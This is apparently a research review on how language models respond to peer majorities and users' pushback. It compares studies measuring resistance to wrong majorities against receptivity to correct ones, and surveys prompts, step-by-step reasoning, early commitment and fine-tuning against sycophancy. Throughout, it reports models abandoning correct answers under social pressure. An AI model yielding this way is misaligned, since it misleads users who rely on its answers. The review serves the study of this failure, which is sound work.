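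People seem to need less from a dissenter. When Asch used a dissenter who was even further from the truth than the majority, errors dropped to 9%. He concluded that dissent itself makes people more independent. Latane and Wolf judged that Allen and Levine's 1969 experiment only partly supported this conclusion. In that experiment, an extreme dissenter helped only on questions of fact, such as visual judgments, while a partner who shared the subject's answer also helped on matters of opinion.

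Hussain and Nielbo see the same ordering in their models, with agreement more effective than mere dissent. The overall pattern does match, but it hides a difference, because their questions were largely factual and a wrong dissenter did help people on questions of that kind. One possible reason is that a person facing a unanimous group worries about standing out alone, and any dissenter relieves that worry. A language model reading four lines of invented votes has no obvious equivalent of this worry, so a wrong dissenter mostly just adds another answer to the prompt.

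### The line through the results

Hussain and Nielbo plotted each prompt's average receptivity against its average resistance and fitted a straight line to the six points (five prompts and the condition with no added prompt). R², the share of the variation in resistance that the line accounts for, was 0.88 on MMLU, 0.80 on GPQA and 0.90 on SimpleQA. They call the line a frontier because moving along it raises one quantity and lowers the other.

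With the line refitted to the published averages, resistance on MMLU falls by 0.48 points for each extra point of receptivity, so a one-point gain in resistance goes with a loss of about two points in receptivity. The loss is about 1.7 points on GPQA and a little under one on SimpleQA.

Six points are few for a regression, and averaging over dissimilar models can produce a trend that none of them shows. Hussain and Nielbo therefore fitted a separate line for each model. The slope was negative for 22 of the 23 models on MMLU and for all 23 on the other datasets, so it is very unlikely that averaging created the trade-off. The sign of the slope doesn't show how closely a model's points follow its line, however, and the points for individual models may well be scattered.

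Even the averages scatter somewhat around the line. On MMLU, Question Distillation lies about two points above it, having gained 5.1 points of resistance and lost 5.8 of receptivity. Anchored Reconsideration gained slightly less resistance and lost nearly twice as much receptivity. This difference would matter to a developer who has to accept a trade-off, but it may be noise, because each prompt was tested in only one wording and results varied between models.

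Even without an added prompt, more accurate models kept more of their right answers against wrong majorities but accepted fewer corrections from right ones. The questions may partly explain why they accepted fewer corrections, because those that a strong model still gets wrong are likely to have tempting wrong options.

### Why a prompt that asks for good judgment still trades

Hussain and Nielbo wrote the Anchored Reconsideration prompt to raise both measures. In it, they ask the model to decide on the merits, as a user would want. The prompt scored between Empowered Persona and Reflection on MMLU.

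They attribute the failure to the model's limited information. When it answers immediately, it has only its own inclination and the peers' assertion, so it can't tell four confident peers who are right from four who are wrong. An instruction can change how much weight the model gives the group, but the new weight applies whether the group is right or wrong.

A simple threshold makes the argument exact. Let s be how strongly the model favours its own answer over the peers' answer, and let t be the pull of their agreement. The model keeps its answer when s exceeds t. Leaving aside the few cases where it picks a third answer,

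R = P(s > t | solo answer right)

U = P(s < t | solo answer wrong)

An instruction to stand firm lowers the confidence a model needs to keep its answer against a majority. However the instruction is phrased, the model then keeps more of its right answers when the majority is wrong, but also more of its wrong answers when the majority is right. Improving both results requires changing the model's confidence itself, so that it is surer when it is right or less sure when it is wrong. Written reasoning can do this on some subjects, because it gives the model a derivation to check answers against.

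The argument assumes that wording has no effect on s, which the experiment doesn't prove. Even with no added prompt, models on MMLU held on to right answers far more often than wrong ones, keeping 74.9% of their right answers and failing to adopt about 40% of the corrections. Their own confidence, or the plausibility of the peers' answers, must have carried some information. A prompt might help a model use that information better. None of the five prompts included, for example, an instruction to switch only when the model was unsure of its own answer.

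Anchored Reconsideration was also less neutral than its purpose suggests. It forbids the model to change its answer unless it can name a reason, which puts the burden of proof on the peers. The peers gave answers without reasons, so the model had none to name. The prompt also left out the model's solo answer, and the model could reply with only one letter. Taken literally, the instruction requires a model in this position to keep its answer, and that is roughly what happened. A fairer version would apply the same standard to keeping and changing an answer, and would give the model something to judge.

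### Peers with different records or reasons

If right and wrong peers differ in some visible way, the prompt contains evidence about whom to believe. An instruction could then direct the model to that evidence.

*Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave small models two peers, one always right and one always wrong, along with five earlier rounds of their answers. In the ordinary version, everything appeared in a single prompt. In the two-step version, the model first saw only the history and wrote a profile of each peer's reliability, then received that profile with the new question and the peers' new answers. Splitting the task this way raised accuracy without any training. On a set of coding problems where peers gave only their answers, Qwen 2.5-3B rose from 50.0% to 75.7% and Llama 3.2-3B from 37.8% to 63.5%. Qwen had scored 66.2% with no peers, so seeing their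 answers lowered its accuracy in the single-prompt version but raised it in the two-step version.

This is good evidence that a prompting procedure can make a model selective when its peers' records differ. But the task is much easier than facing a false majority, because one peer was always right and a model that identified it could copy its answers. Zhou and colleagues also report overall accuracy rather than the two separate rates, and a model that must answer immediately can't write a profile first.

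Models don't necessarily use a record of their peers' past answers when they have one. Zhou and colleagues tested models trained with reinforcement learning to answer correctly in the single-prompt version. They switched the peers' roles at the final question, so that the peer with the perfect record was wrong. A model that relied on the record should have failed badly. When the peers showed their reasoning, however, accuracy stayed between 81% and 89%, because the models were judging the current replies and largely ignoring the history.

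Worked solutions evidently helped these models choose between a right and a wrong peer, even when the wrong peer had the better record. But when both peers were wrong, accuracy fell to between 20% and 49%. The experiment by Hussain and Nielbo gave models much less to assess, since its one-line reason said only that the answer "aligns with the standard interpretation", which a peer could say of any answer. This reason increased yielding by 2.1 points on MMLU, though in only 14 of the 23 models.

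*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) suggests that accumulated evidence about a source can help a model judge how far to trust it when a general warning doesn't. After a warning that reports weren't always accurate, one model refused to assess reporters far more often. Refusals rose from 34% to 72% for reporters described as Black and from 13% to 37% for those described as white. When the model did assess a reporter, the trust it expressed barely changed, falling from 0.83 to 0.77. When it could see over successive rounds what had turned out to be true, the reliability it assigned rose from 0.51 to 0.76 as the record grew.

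*Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) found that the four more capable models it tested checked a partner 60–85% less once the partner had proved reliable, while smaller ones changed little or not at all. Better-placed trust doesn't necessarily lead to better answers, however. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (2026), a memory of past dealings changed which peers agents consulted, but their accuracy didn't detectably improve. A good record can also mislead agents, as it did in Weng and colleagues' Trust protocol.

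Hussain and Nielbo's argument is strongest for the case they tested, in which a unanimous group with no history makes bare claims. It doesn't extend to every prompt about peers, because a prompt that shows peers' past accuracy or their reasoning gives the model a basis for treating them differently. None of these experiments combined such evidence with a unanimous majority and measured both resistance and receptivity, which is the test that would settle how far prompting can go.

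### When Reflection pays

For an operator whose agents see only bare votes, the choice of prompt depends on which kind of disagreement is more common. Let a be the number of questions on which the model is right and its peers unite on a wrong answer, and b the number on which the model is wrong and its peers unite on the right one. With the MMLU figures, Reflection changes the number of correct answers by

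0.079·a − 0.153·b

This is positive only when a/b exceeds 15.3/7.9, or about 1.9, which means false majorities that oppose a correct model must be nearly twice as common as correct majorities that oppose a wrong one.

Suppose an accounting firm has five assistants, built on different models, answer tax questions. The last one reads the other four answers before giving its own. Alone, it would get 750 of 1,000 questions right. The other four agree on a wrong answer for 30 of those 750 and on the right answer for 100 of the 250 it would get wrong, a ratio of 0.3. Reflection would save about 2 right answers and lose about 15 corrections, so the firm would get about 13 fewer correct answers.

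The same model could also be used in a shopping assistant that reads product reviews, many of them planted by sellers. Without the reviews, it would again answer 750 of 1,000 questions correctly. The reviews would agree on a false claim for 300 of those questions and point to the right answer on 40 of the other 250, a ratio of 7.5. Reflection would save about 24 answers and lose about 6, for a net gain of about 18. With the prompt, the model would still lose about 52 of the 300 right answers that the reviews contradict, so removing the planted reviews would help more.

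The threshold of 1.9 is uncertain. The 95% intervals on MMLU run from 4.5 to 11.6 points for the gain in resistance and from 11.6 to 19.1 for the loss of receptivity. Pairing their opposite ends gives break-even ratios from 1.0 to 4.2. Each invented deployment stays on the same side of the threshold throughout that range, but a deployment with a ratio of 2 or 3 could fall on either side.

The ratio also varies with the material. It is about 1.9 on GPQA again, but 0.8 on SimpleQA, where Reflection gained more resistance than it lost receptivity. However, the models averaged only 9.4% on SimpleQA alone, or 94 right answers in 1,000, so Reflection had few right answers to protect. Even if the peers united on a wrong answer for all 94, Reflection would raise overall accuracy only if the peers corrected the model on fewer than about 118 of the 906 questions it got wrong.

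These calculations treat every error as equally bad. If abandoning a right answer is four times as bad for the accounting firm as missing a correction, the MMLU break-even ratio drops to about 0.5. The firm's panel has a ratio of 0.3, so the firm is still better off without the prompt.

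## Reasoning first, reflecting afterwards and committing before exposure

The immediate-answer prompts gave a model only its own inclination and its peers' bare claims to weigh. A developer can give it more to consider by having it reason in writing before its final answer, asking it to reconsider after that answer, or making it record an answer before it sees any peers' answers. These changes are easy to confuse, but a model may read the votes before it starts reasoning, or commit to an early answer without reasoning at all.

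### Reasoning with the votes in view

Hussain and Nielbo tested a sixth prompt, which keeps the four scripted peers and tells the model to work through the question step by step before deciding. The model can write up to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), and the software reads its answer from the end of the text. One of the 23 models, OLMo-2-32B, took the closing request for an option letter literally and wrote no reasoning. Excluding this model barely changed the results on GPQA and SimpleQA.

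On MMLU as a whole, reasoning raised resistance by 2.6 points and receptivity by 2.2, but either change could easily be due to chance. A clearer pattern appeared when Hussain and Nielbo divided MMLU's 57 subjects into two groups. They classed 20 as derivable, meaning that one can typically work out the answers from the question and general principles. These include college physics, formal logic and professional accounting. The other 37, such as anatomy, professional law and world religions, mostly require recall.

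The table gives the average rates without and with reasoning, in percent, and the change in points. Small mismatches come from rounding.

| Questions | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, derivable subjects | 70.7 → 77.9 (+7.2) | 62.9 → 72.5 (+9.6) |
| MMLU, recall subjects | 76.3 → 77.1 (+0.9) | 57.9 → 56.7 (−1.3) |
| GPQA | 41.1 → 45.8 (+4.7) | 70.0 → 60.0 (−10.0) |
| SimpleQA | 17.8 → 23.7 (+5.9) | 94.3 → 86.9 (−7.3) |

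Reasoning improved both resistance and receptivity only on the derivable subjects. The 95% intervals for the gains are 2.0 to 12.4 points for resistance and 0.4 to 19.2 for receptivity, so the gain in receptivity could be very small. On GPQA and SimpleQA, reasoning improved one measure but worsened the other, much as the immediate-answer prompts did.

Hussain and Nielbo argue that a derivation helps only when the model can complete it. SimpleQA tests obscure facts, which can't be derived. Answers to GPQA's science questions can be derived, but these models get few of them right, and a flawed derivation is no evidence for its conclusion. Question difficulty can't fully explain when derivation helps, because the models did worse on the derivable MMLU subjects than on the recall subjects (66.0% correct against 79.2% when answering alone).

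Hussain and Nielbo drew the boundary between derivable and recall subjects after seeing the pattern across the three datasets, so they could have placed it to favor their result. They checked it in two ways. First, a rater who had only the written rule and the list of subjects agreed with them on 56 of the 57 subjects, all but astronomy. Second, they halved each list by taking every other subject in alphabetical order. In both halves, reasoning improved receptivity more on the derivable subjects than on the recall subjects, by 11.6 and 10.7 points. It also improved resistance more on the derivable subjects, by 5.5 and 7.2 points. So the rule is clear enough for someone else to apply, and the effect doesn't come from just a handful of subjects. But both checks reuse the same benchmark, and the second reuses the same answers, so the split still needs to be tested on new questions.

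The gain in receptivity is harder to interpret. Hussain and Nielbo used immediate answers to decide which questions each model got wrong alone, and they didn't test the models reasoning without peers. Some of those wrong answers were probably slips that a few lines of working would have fixed. If a model reasons among correct peers and reaches the right answer, the result counts as an accepted correction, even if the model solved the problem itself and ignored the peers. The user gets a right answer either way, but the experiment doesn't show that reasoning makes a model better at judging its peers' answers. The same model might have gained as much by reasoning alone.

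*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) also found that step-by-step reasoning increased resistance. The study tested 12 open models on nine tasks, with seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. Reasoning cut the rate at which models adopted that answer from 13.3% to 6.7%.

Reasoning also made the models less sensitive to who was speaking. Soffer and colleagues told each model that it belonged to Group Blue, an arbitrary label. When answering immediately, models followed a wrong majority from Group Blue 16.4% of the time and one from Group Green 4.2% of the time. With reasoning, the rates were 8.0% and 4.8%. This narrowing is an improvement because the labels contain no information about who is right. But the majority was always wrong, so the experiment can't show whether reasoning also made the models slower to accept a correction.

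### A first answer on record, then six peers

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) measures both how peers mislead a model and how they correct it in a two-round conversation. It tests four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 2,500 multiple-choice questions from seven datasets, covering logical deduction, object tracking, science, common misconceptions and other subjects. The model first answers alone and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. Six scripted peers then each give a one-line answer without reasons, and the model answers again with its first answer still in the conversation.

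The six peers are all right, all wrong or split. In a split group, three give the right answer and the other three each give a different wrong one. Qu and colleagues' "harmful revision" is slightly broader than yielding because it counts a switch to any wrong answer. Their "beneficial revision" is the same as receptivity. The table gives both rates in percent.

| Model | Harmful, split peers | Harmful, all wrong | Beneficial, split peers | Beneficial, all right |
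|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 95.5 | 55.6 | 98.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7 | 61.3 | 24.4 | 39.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5 | 18.4 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8 | 79.6 | 44.0 | 59.0 |
| All four | 15.6 | 62.9 | 32.7 | 51.5 |

Unanimity adds 47.3 points to harmful revision but only 18.8 to beneficial revision, and Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. That conclusion depends heavily on using the split group as the baseline. The right answer already has the most votes in that group, so a model that sides with the largest faction will lose few right answers and correct many wrong ones even when the peers are not unanimous.

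Qwen2.5-7B is close to such a model. It was about as easy to correct as to mislead, giving up 95.5% of its right answers when its peers were unanimously wrong and correcting 98.2% of its wrong ones when they were unanimously right. Measured from the split group, though, the first rate rose by 91 points and the second by 43. The final rates for all four models are a fairer comparison and much closer together, at 62.9% for giving up right answers and 51.5% for correcting wrong ones. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the questions, since those a model got wrong are likely to be harder, as Qu and colleagues acknowledge.

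Models can change their answers when asked a second time, even when nobody disagrees with them. When all six peers said only that they were unsure, the models still changed 25.3% of their answers. Qwen2.5-7B changed 7.4% and Mistral-7B 44.3%. Some of the changes that look like yielding in a two-round test are therefore instability that would appear whatever the peers said.

To test the effect of reasoning, Qu and colleagues told the models to think step by step and give a short rationale in both rounds. Harmful revision fell from 63.9% to 36.5% when the peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, but beneficial revision also fell, from 52.7% to 32.5%, when they unanimously gave the right one. (The starting rates are slightly higher than in the table because they also include prompts in which one peer has a title such as "team leader".) The models mostly missed beneficial revisions by repeating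 their first answer, which they did for 50.3% of wrong first answers, up from 27.4%.

### Why reasoning raised receptivity in one study and lowered it in the other

Both studies found that reasoning helps models keep right answers. Hussain and Nielbo found that it also increased corrections by 9.6 points on derivable subjects, but Qu and colleagues found that it reduced them by about 20 points.

Model size is the most obvious possible explanation. Hussain and Nielbo's models have 14 to 70 billion parameters, so they can probably complete more derivations than models half that size or smaller. Several of Qu and colleagues' tasks, such as tracking five objects through a series of swaps, are derivable in principle but easy to get wrong. If size is the explanation, their small models had trouble deriving the answers, as the larger models did on GPQA, where reasoning also made models refuse corrections.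 This is a plausible guess, since neither study varied size while holding everything else fixed.

The two studies also sorted questions differently, which could produce opposite results from identical behaviour. Hussain and Nielbo used the model's immediate answers, while Qu and colleagues used the first-round answers, which in the reasoning condition the model gave after reasoning.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without reasoning, and reasoning alone would fix 10 of its 40 errors. Without reasoning, it accepts its peers' corrections on 20 of the 40. Reasoning makes it less likely to accept a correction, so it accepts only 12 of the 30 it still needs. Hussain and Nielbo's method would count the 10 errors fixed by reasoning along with these 12, so measured receptivity would rise from 50% to 55% (22 of 40). Qu and colleagues' method would exclude the 10 questions the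 model solved before seeing its peers' answers, so measured receptivity would fall from 50% to 40% (12 of 30).

This example is invented, and nobody has published the figures needed to tell how much of the real gap it explains. But it shows how a model can get a higher receptivity score in the first design even though its peers influence it less.

The amount of reasoning differed too. Qu and colleagues asked for a brief explanation, while Hussain and Nielbo allowed 2,048 tokens. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) tested the effect of length directly, but with a single user instead of a majority. The model gave an immediate answer, the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the model could then write a reply of limited length before its final answer.

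With a limit of 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%. For Qwen3-8B, the longer limit nearly doubled the share of wrong answers corrected, from 21.8% to 43.1%, while the share of right answers abandoned barely changed (13.0% and 12.6%). If the same holds among peers, a short rationale may be long enough for a model to defend its first answer but too short for it to find the mistake.

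The user in Lee's study never named an answer, so the models must have found their corrections themselves. This makes it more likely that some of Hussain and Nielbo's "accepted" corrections were also made without the peers' influence. Lee's models gave their first answers without reasoning and might have improved just as much if they had been able to reason without any pushback, which complicates Lee's conclusion that the user's pushback raised accuracy.

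Qu and colleagues offer a further explanation: in their reasoning condition, the first rationale stays in the conversation, and a model that has reasoned its way to a wrong answer may keep relying on that rationale when its peers object. Hussain and Nielbo's models saw no earlier answer or rationale of their own. Lee's models saw only the letter of their earlier answer, and they still made many corrections when they had room to reason. So if something in the conversation history makes a model keep its answer, an earlier rationale is a more likely cause than an earlier answer. One could test this by deleting the rationale before the second round and keeping the answer, which none of these studies did.

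### A second look after the votes

To test reflection, Qu and colleagues added a third round after the model had answered among its peers. They told the model to reflect on the whole conversation, consider whether the peers should influence its decision and whether the question supported its answer, and keep or change that answer. This instruction was fairly neutral, whereas BenchForm's reflection prompt explicitly favoured the model's own judgment.

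The neutral version still pushed models back towards their first answers. Harmful revision fell from 63.9% to 41.2% when peers were unanimously wrong, but beneficial revision also fell, from 52.7% to 33.4%, when peers were unanimously right. Qu and colleagues describe the extra round as a partial reset because it mainly returned the model to the answer it gave before it saw its peers' answers.

In the third round, models returned to a right answer 41.1% of the time after unanimous wrong peers had talked them out of it, and to a mistake 27.7% of the time after unanimous right peers had corrected it. The models could evidently tell some good first answers from bad ones, but not well enough to keep most of the reset's benefit without also bringing back mistakes.

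At these rates, reflection gains 22.7 points of resistance and loses 19.3 of receptivity. It raises accuracy if false majorities that oppose a right model are more than 0.85 times as common as right majorities that oppose a wrong one. Hussain and Nielbo's one-sentence Reflection prompt needed a ratio of about 1.9 on MMLU. A separate second turn may therefore give a better trade-off than a prompt that asks the model to reconsider but lets it answer with only one letter, though the comparison is loose because the models and questions also differ. The accounting firm in the earlier example had a ratio of 0.3 and would lose accuracy under either method.

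In both of these reflection methods, the model still sees the votes while it reconsiders. A model can also reconsider without seeing anything from its peers, and *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) favours this isolated self-correction over unguided debate among copies of the same model.

### Committing before the peers appear

If a model can solve a task by working through a derivation, Hussain and Nielbo recommend taking it through that derivation before it sees its peers' answers. Soffer and colleagues likewise advise developers to collect independent judgments first. Neither study tested that order. Hussain and Nielbo's reasoning prompt gives the four votes before the instruction to reason, so "reasoning first" there means reasoning before the final answer but after seeing the votes. The model also answers alone, but in a separate prompt that it can no longer see when it gets the votes. The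 order could well matter, since Hussain and Nielbo cite earlier evidence that a suggested answer can steer a model's written reasoning without appearing in it.

The idea has a precedent in Deutsch and Gerard's 1955 experiment, which varied commitment as well as anonymity. Some students wrote down each judgment before they learned what the others had said. Some of them expected to throw their sheets away, others signed theirs for the experimenters to collect, and a third group wrote on an erasable pad and wiped it after each trial. Writing on paper greatly reduced the errors caused by the group's influence, even when nobody else would see the sheet, while writing on the erasable pad helped less. Deutsch and Gerard reasoned that people feel some pressure to agree with their own earlier judgment, which competes with the pressure to agree with the group.

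Unlike a student, who still remembers an answer after wiping the pad, a language model has access to its earlier answer only if the prompt still contains it. If a developer records a model's answer and then asks again in a fresh prompt, the model has no way to tell that it has already committed to an answer.

Qu and colleagues' models could all see their own first answers, yet they still gave up 62.9% of the correct ones when their peers unanimously gave a wrong answer. Committing to an answer in this way is clearly not enough. But there was no matching condition in which the models hadn't answered first, so the result can't show whether commitment helped, or by how much.

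*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) makes that comparison for false majorities. Models completed factual statements that take two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. Ni and Zou kept only the statements that a model completed correctly on its own. Three scripted peers then gave the same wrong answer, and the model completed the statement in a few words, with no reasoning. In one version, the model's first answer remained visible. In another, the words "(answer submitted)" replaced it. In a third, the model hadn't answered in that conversation before the peers did.

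The figures are the percentages of cases in which the model switched to, or gave, the peers' wrong answer.

| Model | First answer visible | First answer hidden | No first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8 | 89 | 62 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39 | 73 | 77 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25 | 36 | 43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90 | 71 | 60 |

A visible first answer considerably protected three of the four models. The difference for Qwen3.5-4B, between 8% and 89%, is larger than the average effect of any prompt that Hussain and Nielbo tried. The text of the answer protected these models. A note that the models had submitted an answer did not consistently help. Two models yielded more with the note than with no first answer, and two yielded less.

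Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, yielded most when its prompt showed that it had been right. That prompt used a different format, with the peers' answers in the user's turn, so the model may have treated them as a user's claim that its answer was wrong. Ni and Zou preregistered their main hypotheses but not this comparison, which they call exploratory.

They were mainly interested in what happens inside a model that yields. They used a method that translates a model's internal activity into words to look for the unstated middle step (Spain in the example). When the first answer was hidden, all four models still contained traces of that step as they gave the peers' answer. Artificially strengthening the trace brought back the original answer in up to 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, but had no effect on Gemma or Llama. A trace isn't a belief, but finding one fits with Qu and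 colleagues' result that many models return to a right answer when they look again, since yielding evidently doesn't always erase the knowledge behind that answer.

Llama's result has a parallel in research on sycophancy. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, examined a benchmark that had found models more likely to give in when a user objects before the model answers than after. In the benchmark's weaker objections, the user proposed a specific answer only when objecting beforehand. Gupta and colleagues added a version in which the user also proposes one when objecting afterwards.

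With that difference removed, answering first made Llama-3.1-8B more likely to adopt the user's answer, by 33.1 points on multiple-choice questions and 14.4 on free-form ones. It also made Qwen2.5-3B more likely to do so, by 14.3 points. It made Qwen3-4B less likely to do so on multiple-choice questions, by 20.2 points, with no clear difference on free-form ones. These rates combine right and wrong suggestions, and they measure the influence of a single user rather than a majority. But Llama-3.1-8B shifted in the same direction in both experiments, which suggests that developers should test early commitment on their particular model before relying on it.

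None of this shows whether commitment protects right answers in particular or whatever answer the model gave first. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) come closest to answering that in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then gave it advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%. When the advice contradicted its first answer, Gemma changed its answer in 85.0% of cases when the first answer was hidden and 39.2% when it was visible.

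The protection disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues attributed the same visible answer to a different model, so the answer wasn't simply acting as one more vote for it. Gemma also wasn't blindly copying its earlier text. On the trivial task of picking the even number out of two, it changed 74.5% of the visible answers when the researchers had swapped in the wrong number, compared with 8.8% when the answer was right.

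Kumaran and colleagues also compared Gemma's confidence in its first answer with that of an ideal reasoner given the same starting confidence and advice. On a scale from 0 to 1, contrary advice left Gemma 0.30 too unsure when its answer was hidden and 0.09 too sure when it was visible, so seeing the answer more than offset its overreaction to criticism. When the adviser offered no answer, seeing its own answer left Gemma 0.21 too sure, compared with almost no error when the answer was hidden. Nothing in the prompt justified that extra confidence, and on harder questions Gemma would have it in wrong answers as well as right ones. This is a reason to expect that committing to an answer makes a model somewhat less receptive to correction, although Kumaran and colleagues didn't report right and wrong first answers separately in the main task.

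The order that Hussain and Nielbo recommend has had one rough test, in Qu and colleagues' reasoning condition, where models reasoned alone, recorded an answer and then saw their peers' answers. These models kept many more of their right answers than models that recorded an answer without reasoning, but they also accepted far fewer corrections. They were small models with brief rationales, so the order may work better for models that can finish a derivation. To test this, researchers would need to give the same models the same reasoning budget before the votes in one condition and after them in another. They would also need both right and wrong majorities, and a set of questions sorted once, by the answers the models reached when reasoning alone.

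## Fine-tuning on dialogues to resist persuasion, accept it or do both

Fine-tuning could in principle teach a model when to give way to persuasion, but most early attempts taught only resistance, and only to a single user rather than a group.

### Training a model to ignore a suggestion

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, found that models agreed with false sums when the user did, even sums the models could identify as wrong. To correct this, the researchers added users' opinions to public language tasks and trained the model to answer correctly whatever the user thought. Hussain and Nielbo point out that nobody measured the drawbacks of this firmness.

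Some later work has the same gap. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy under Pressure*, fine-tuned models on invented dialogues in which a user pushes a wrong answer and the model reasons its way to rejecting it. They report that the trained models still respond to valid feedback, but their main score, the sycophancy resistance rate, doesn't measure this. The test user always suggests a wrong answer that differs from the model's own, even when the model starts out wrong, so the model never has a correction to accept.

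Training a model to resist persuasion doesn't always work better than a prompt. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) fine-tuned six models on 400 examples each to spot rhetorical tactics. The effects were very uneven, and a prompt worked better for Llama 3.3-70B and Qwen-7B.

Consistency training needs no written dialogues. The developer records the model's answer to a question, adds a biasing cue such as "I like answer A", and trains the model to give the recorded answer anyway, so nobody has to know the right answer. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, found that training on one kind of bias also reduced eight others. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied the method to models up to Gemini 2.5 Flash, along with a variant that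 matches the model's internal activations instead of its words. Accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions held up, which suggests that the training did not damage the models' knowledge, but MMLU does not test whether they still accept corrections.

Consistency training could stop models from accepting corrections, because a model that always repeats its uncued answer meets the training target perfectly but has a receptivity of zero. To measure this effect, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small models with four versions of the method. They then took questions that a model got wrong without a cue and added a cue naming either the right answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of cue on more than half of these questions. Training sharply reduced both rates, and the drop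 for right cues was between 2 points smaller and 7 points larger than the drop for wrong cues.

Changing the training answers to take account of whether the cue was right didn't solve the problem, because it mostly weakened the effect on both right and wrong cues. Training also put the cue before the question, and most versions protected the model much less well when the cue came after the answer options. This weakness could matter for false majorities, since peers in a conversation usually speak after someone has asked the question. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) found that the method amplified sycophancy in models that researchers had deliberately made sycophantic.

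### How Persuasion-Balanced Training builds its examples

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) trains models on persuasion toward both wrong and right answers. Its method, Persuasion-Balanced Training, takes its examples from debates about trivia questions between two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Each model first answers without seeing the other's answer, because otherwise the second tends to copy the first. They then talk for at most four turns in total. At each turn, the speaker writes several replies under different instructions. When its role is to persuade, it writes one reply that uses logic, one that appeals to emotion and one that claims expertise. When its role is to be persuaded, it writes one reply in which it is told never to change its answer and another in which it is told to treat the other model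 as an expert who is always right. Each reply starts a new branch of the conversation, and a branch ends when the models agree.

Every reply gets a score based on the right answers it contains or leads to:

s(y) = c(y) + the sum of s(y′) over all direct replies y′ to y

Here c(y) is 1 if reply y gives the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. A reply therefore earns credit both for being right and for steering the conversation towards the right answer.

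The table shows a simplified tree, with two replies per turn, for the earlier question about the planet with the shortest day. In this example, model 1 starts with Jupiter, which is right, and model 2 starts with Saturn.

| Turn | Reply | Own point | Points from later replies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Model 1 keeps Jupiter | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | Model 1 switches to Saturn | 0 | 0 (the branch ends) | 0 |
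| 4 | Model 1 kept Jupiter, and model 2 switches to it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | Model 1 kept Jupiter, and model 2 keeps Saturn | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two replies to the same message form a training pair, and the reply with the higher score is preferred. Here, model 1's pair trains resistance to a wrong claim, and model 2's pair trains acceptance of a correct one. A separate model checks that the two replies give different answers.

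Taken literally, the formula can also reward stubbornness. Suppose model 1 had started with Saturn and model 2 with Jupiter. If model 1 accepts the correction at turn 3, the branch ends with a score of 1. If it refuses and model 2 then writes three replies that all defend Jupiter, the refusal scores 3. Training on this pair would teach the model to reject a valid correction.

Examples of resistance outnumbered examples of acceptance, so Stengel-Eskin and colleagues discarded some of them to balance the data. They then trained each model in two stages: supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies, followed by Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common form of preference optimization. DPO minimises this loss for each pair:

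L = −log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

In this formula, x is the conversation so far, y⁺ is the preferred reply and y⁻ is the rejected one. π is the probability the model now gives a reply, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage of training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly changes in the probabilities affect the loss. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred reply becomes twice as likely as before and the rejected one half as likely, the loss falls to 0.22 (with β = 1). The loss has no term for truth or persuasion, so what the model learns depends on the pairs of replies used in training.

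### What each kind of training did

For comparison, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also trained models only on examples of resistance or only on examples of acceptance. They ran three tests. In the first, an adversary argued for a false answer over several rounds. In the second, a user replied to the model's answer with "I don't think so. Are you sure?" The third used held-out debates. In half of them, the current answer was right and the next speaker argued for a wrong one, and in the other half it was the reverse.

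These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B in percent, averaged over three training runs.

| Measure | No added training | Accept-only | Resist-only | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts misinformation | 60.82 | 85.78 | 15.13 | 22.69 |
| Accuracy before "Are you sure?" | 73.10 | 65.20 | 43.87 | 73.17 |
| Accuracy after "Are you sure?" | 40.10 | 55.70 | 43.47 | 73.40 |
| Debates: keeps the right answer | 54.52 | 41.69 | 50.72 | 80.41 |
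| Debates: adopts the right answer | 61.50 | 66.21 | 13.67 | 68.72 |
| Debates: overall accuracy | 58.01 | 53.95 | 32.19 | 74.56 |

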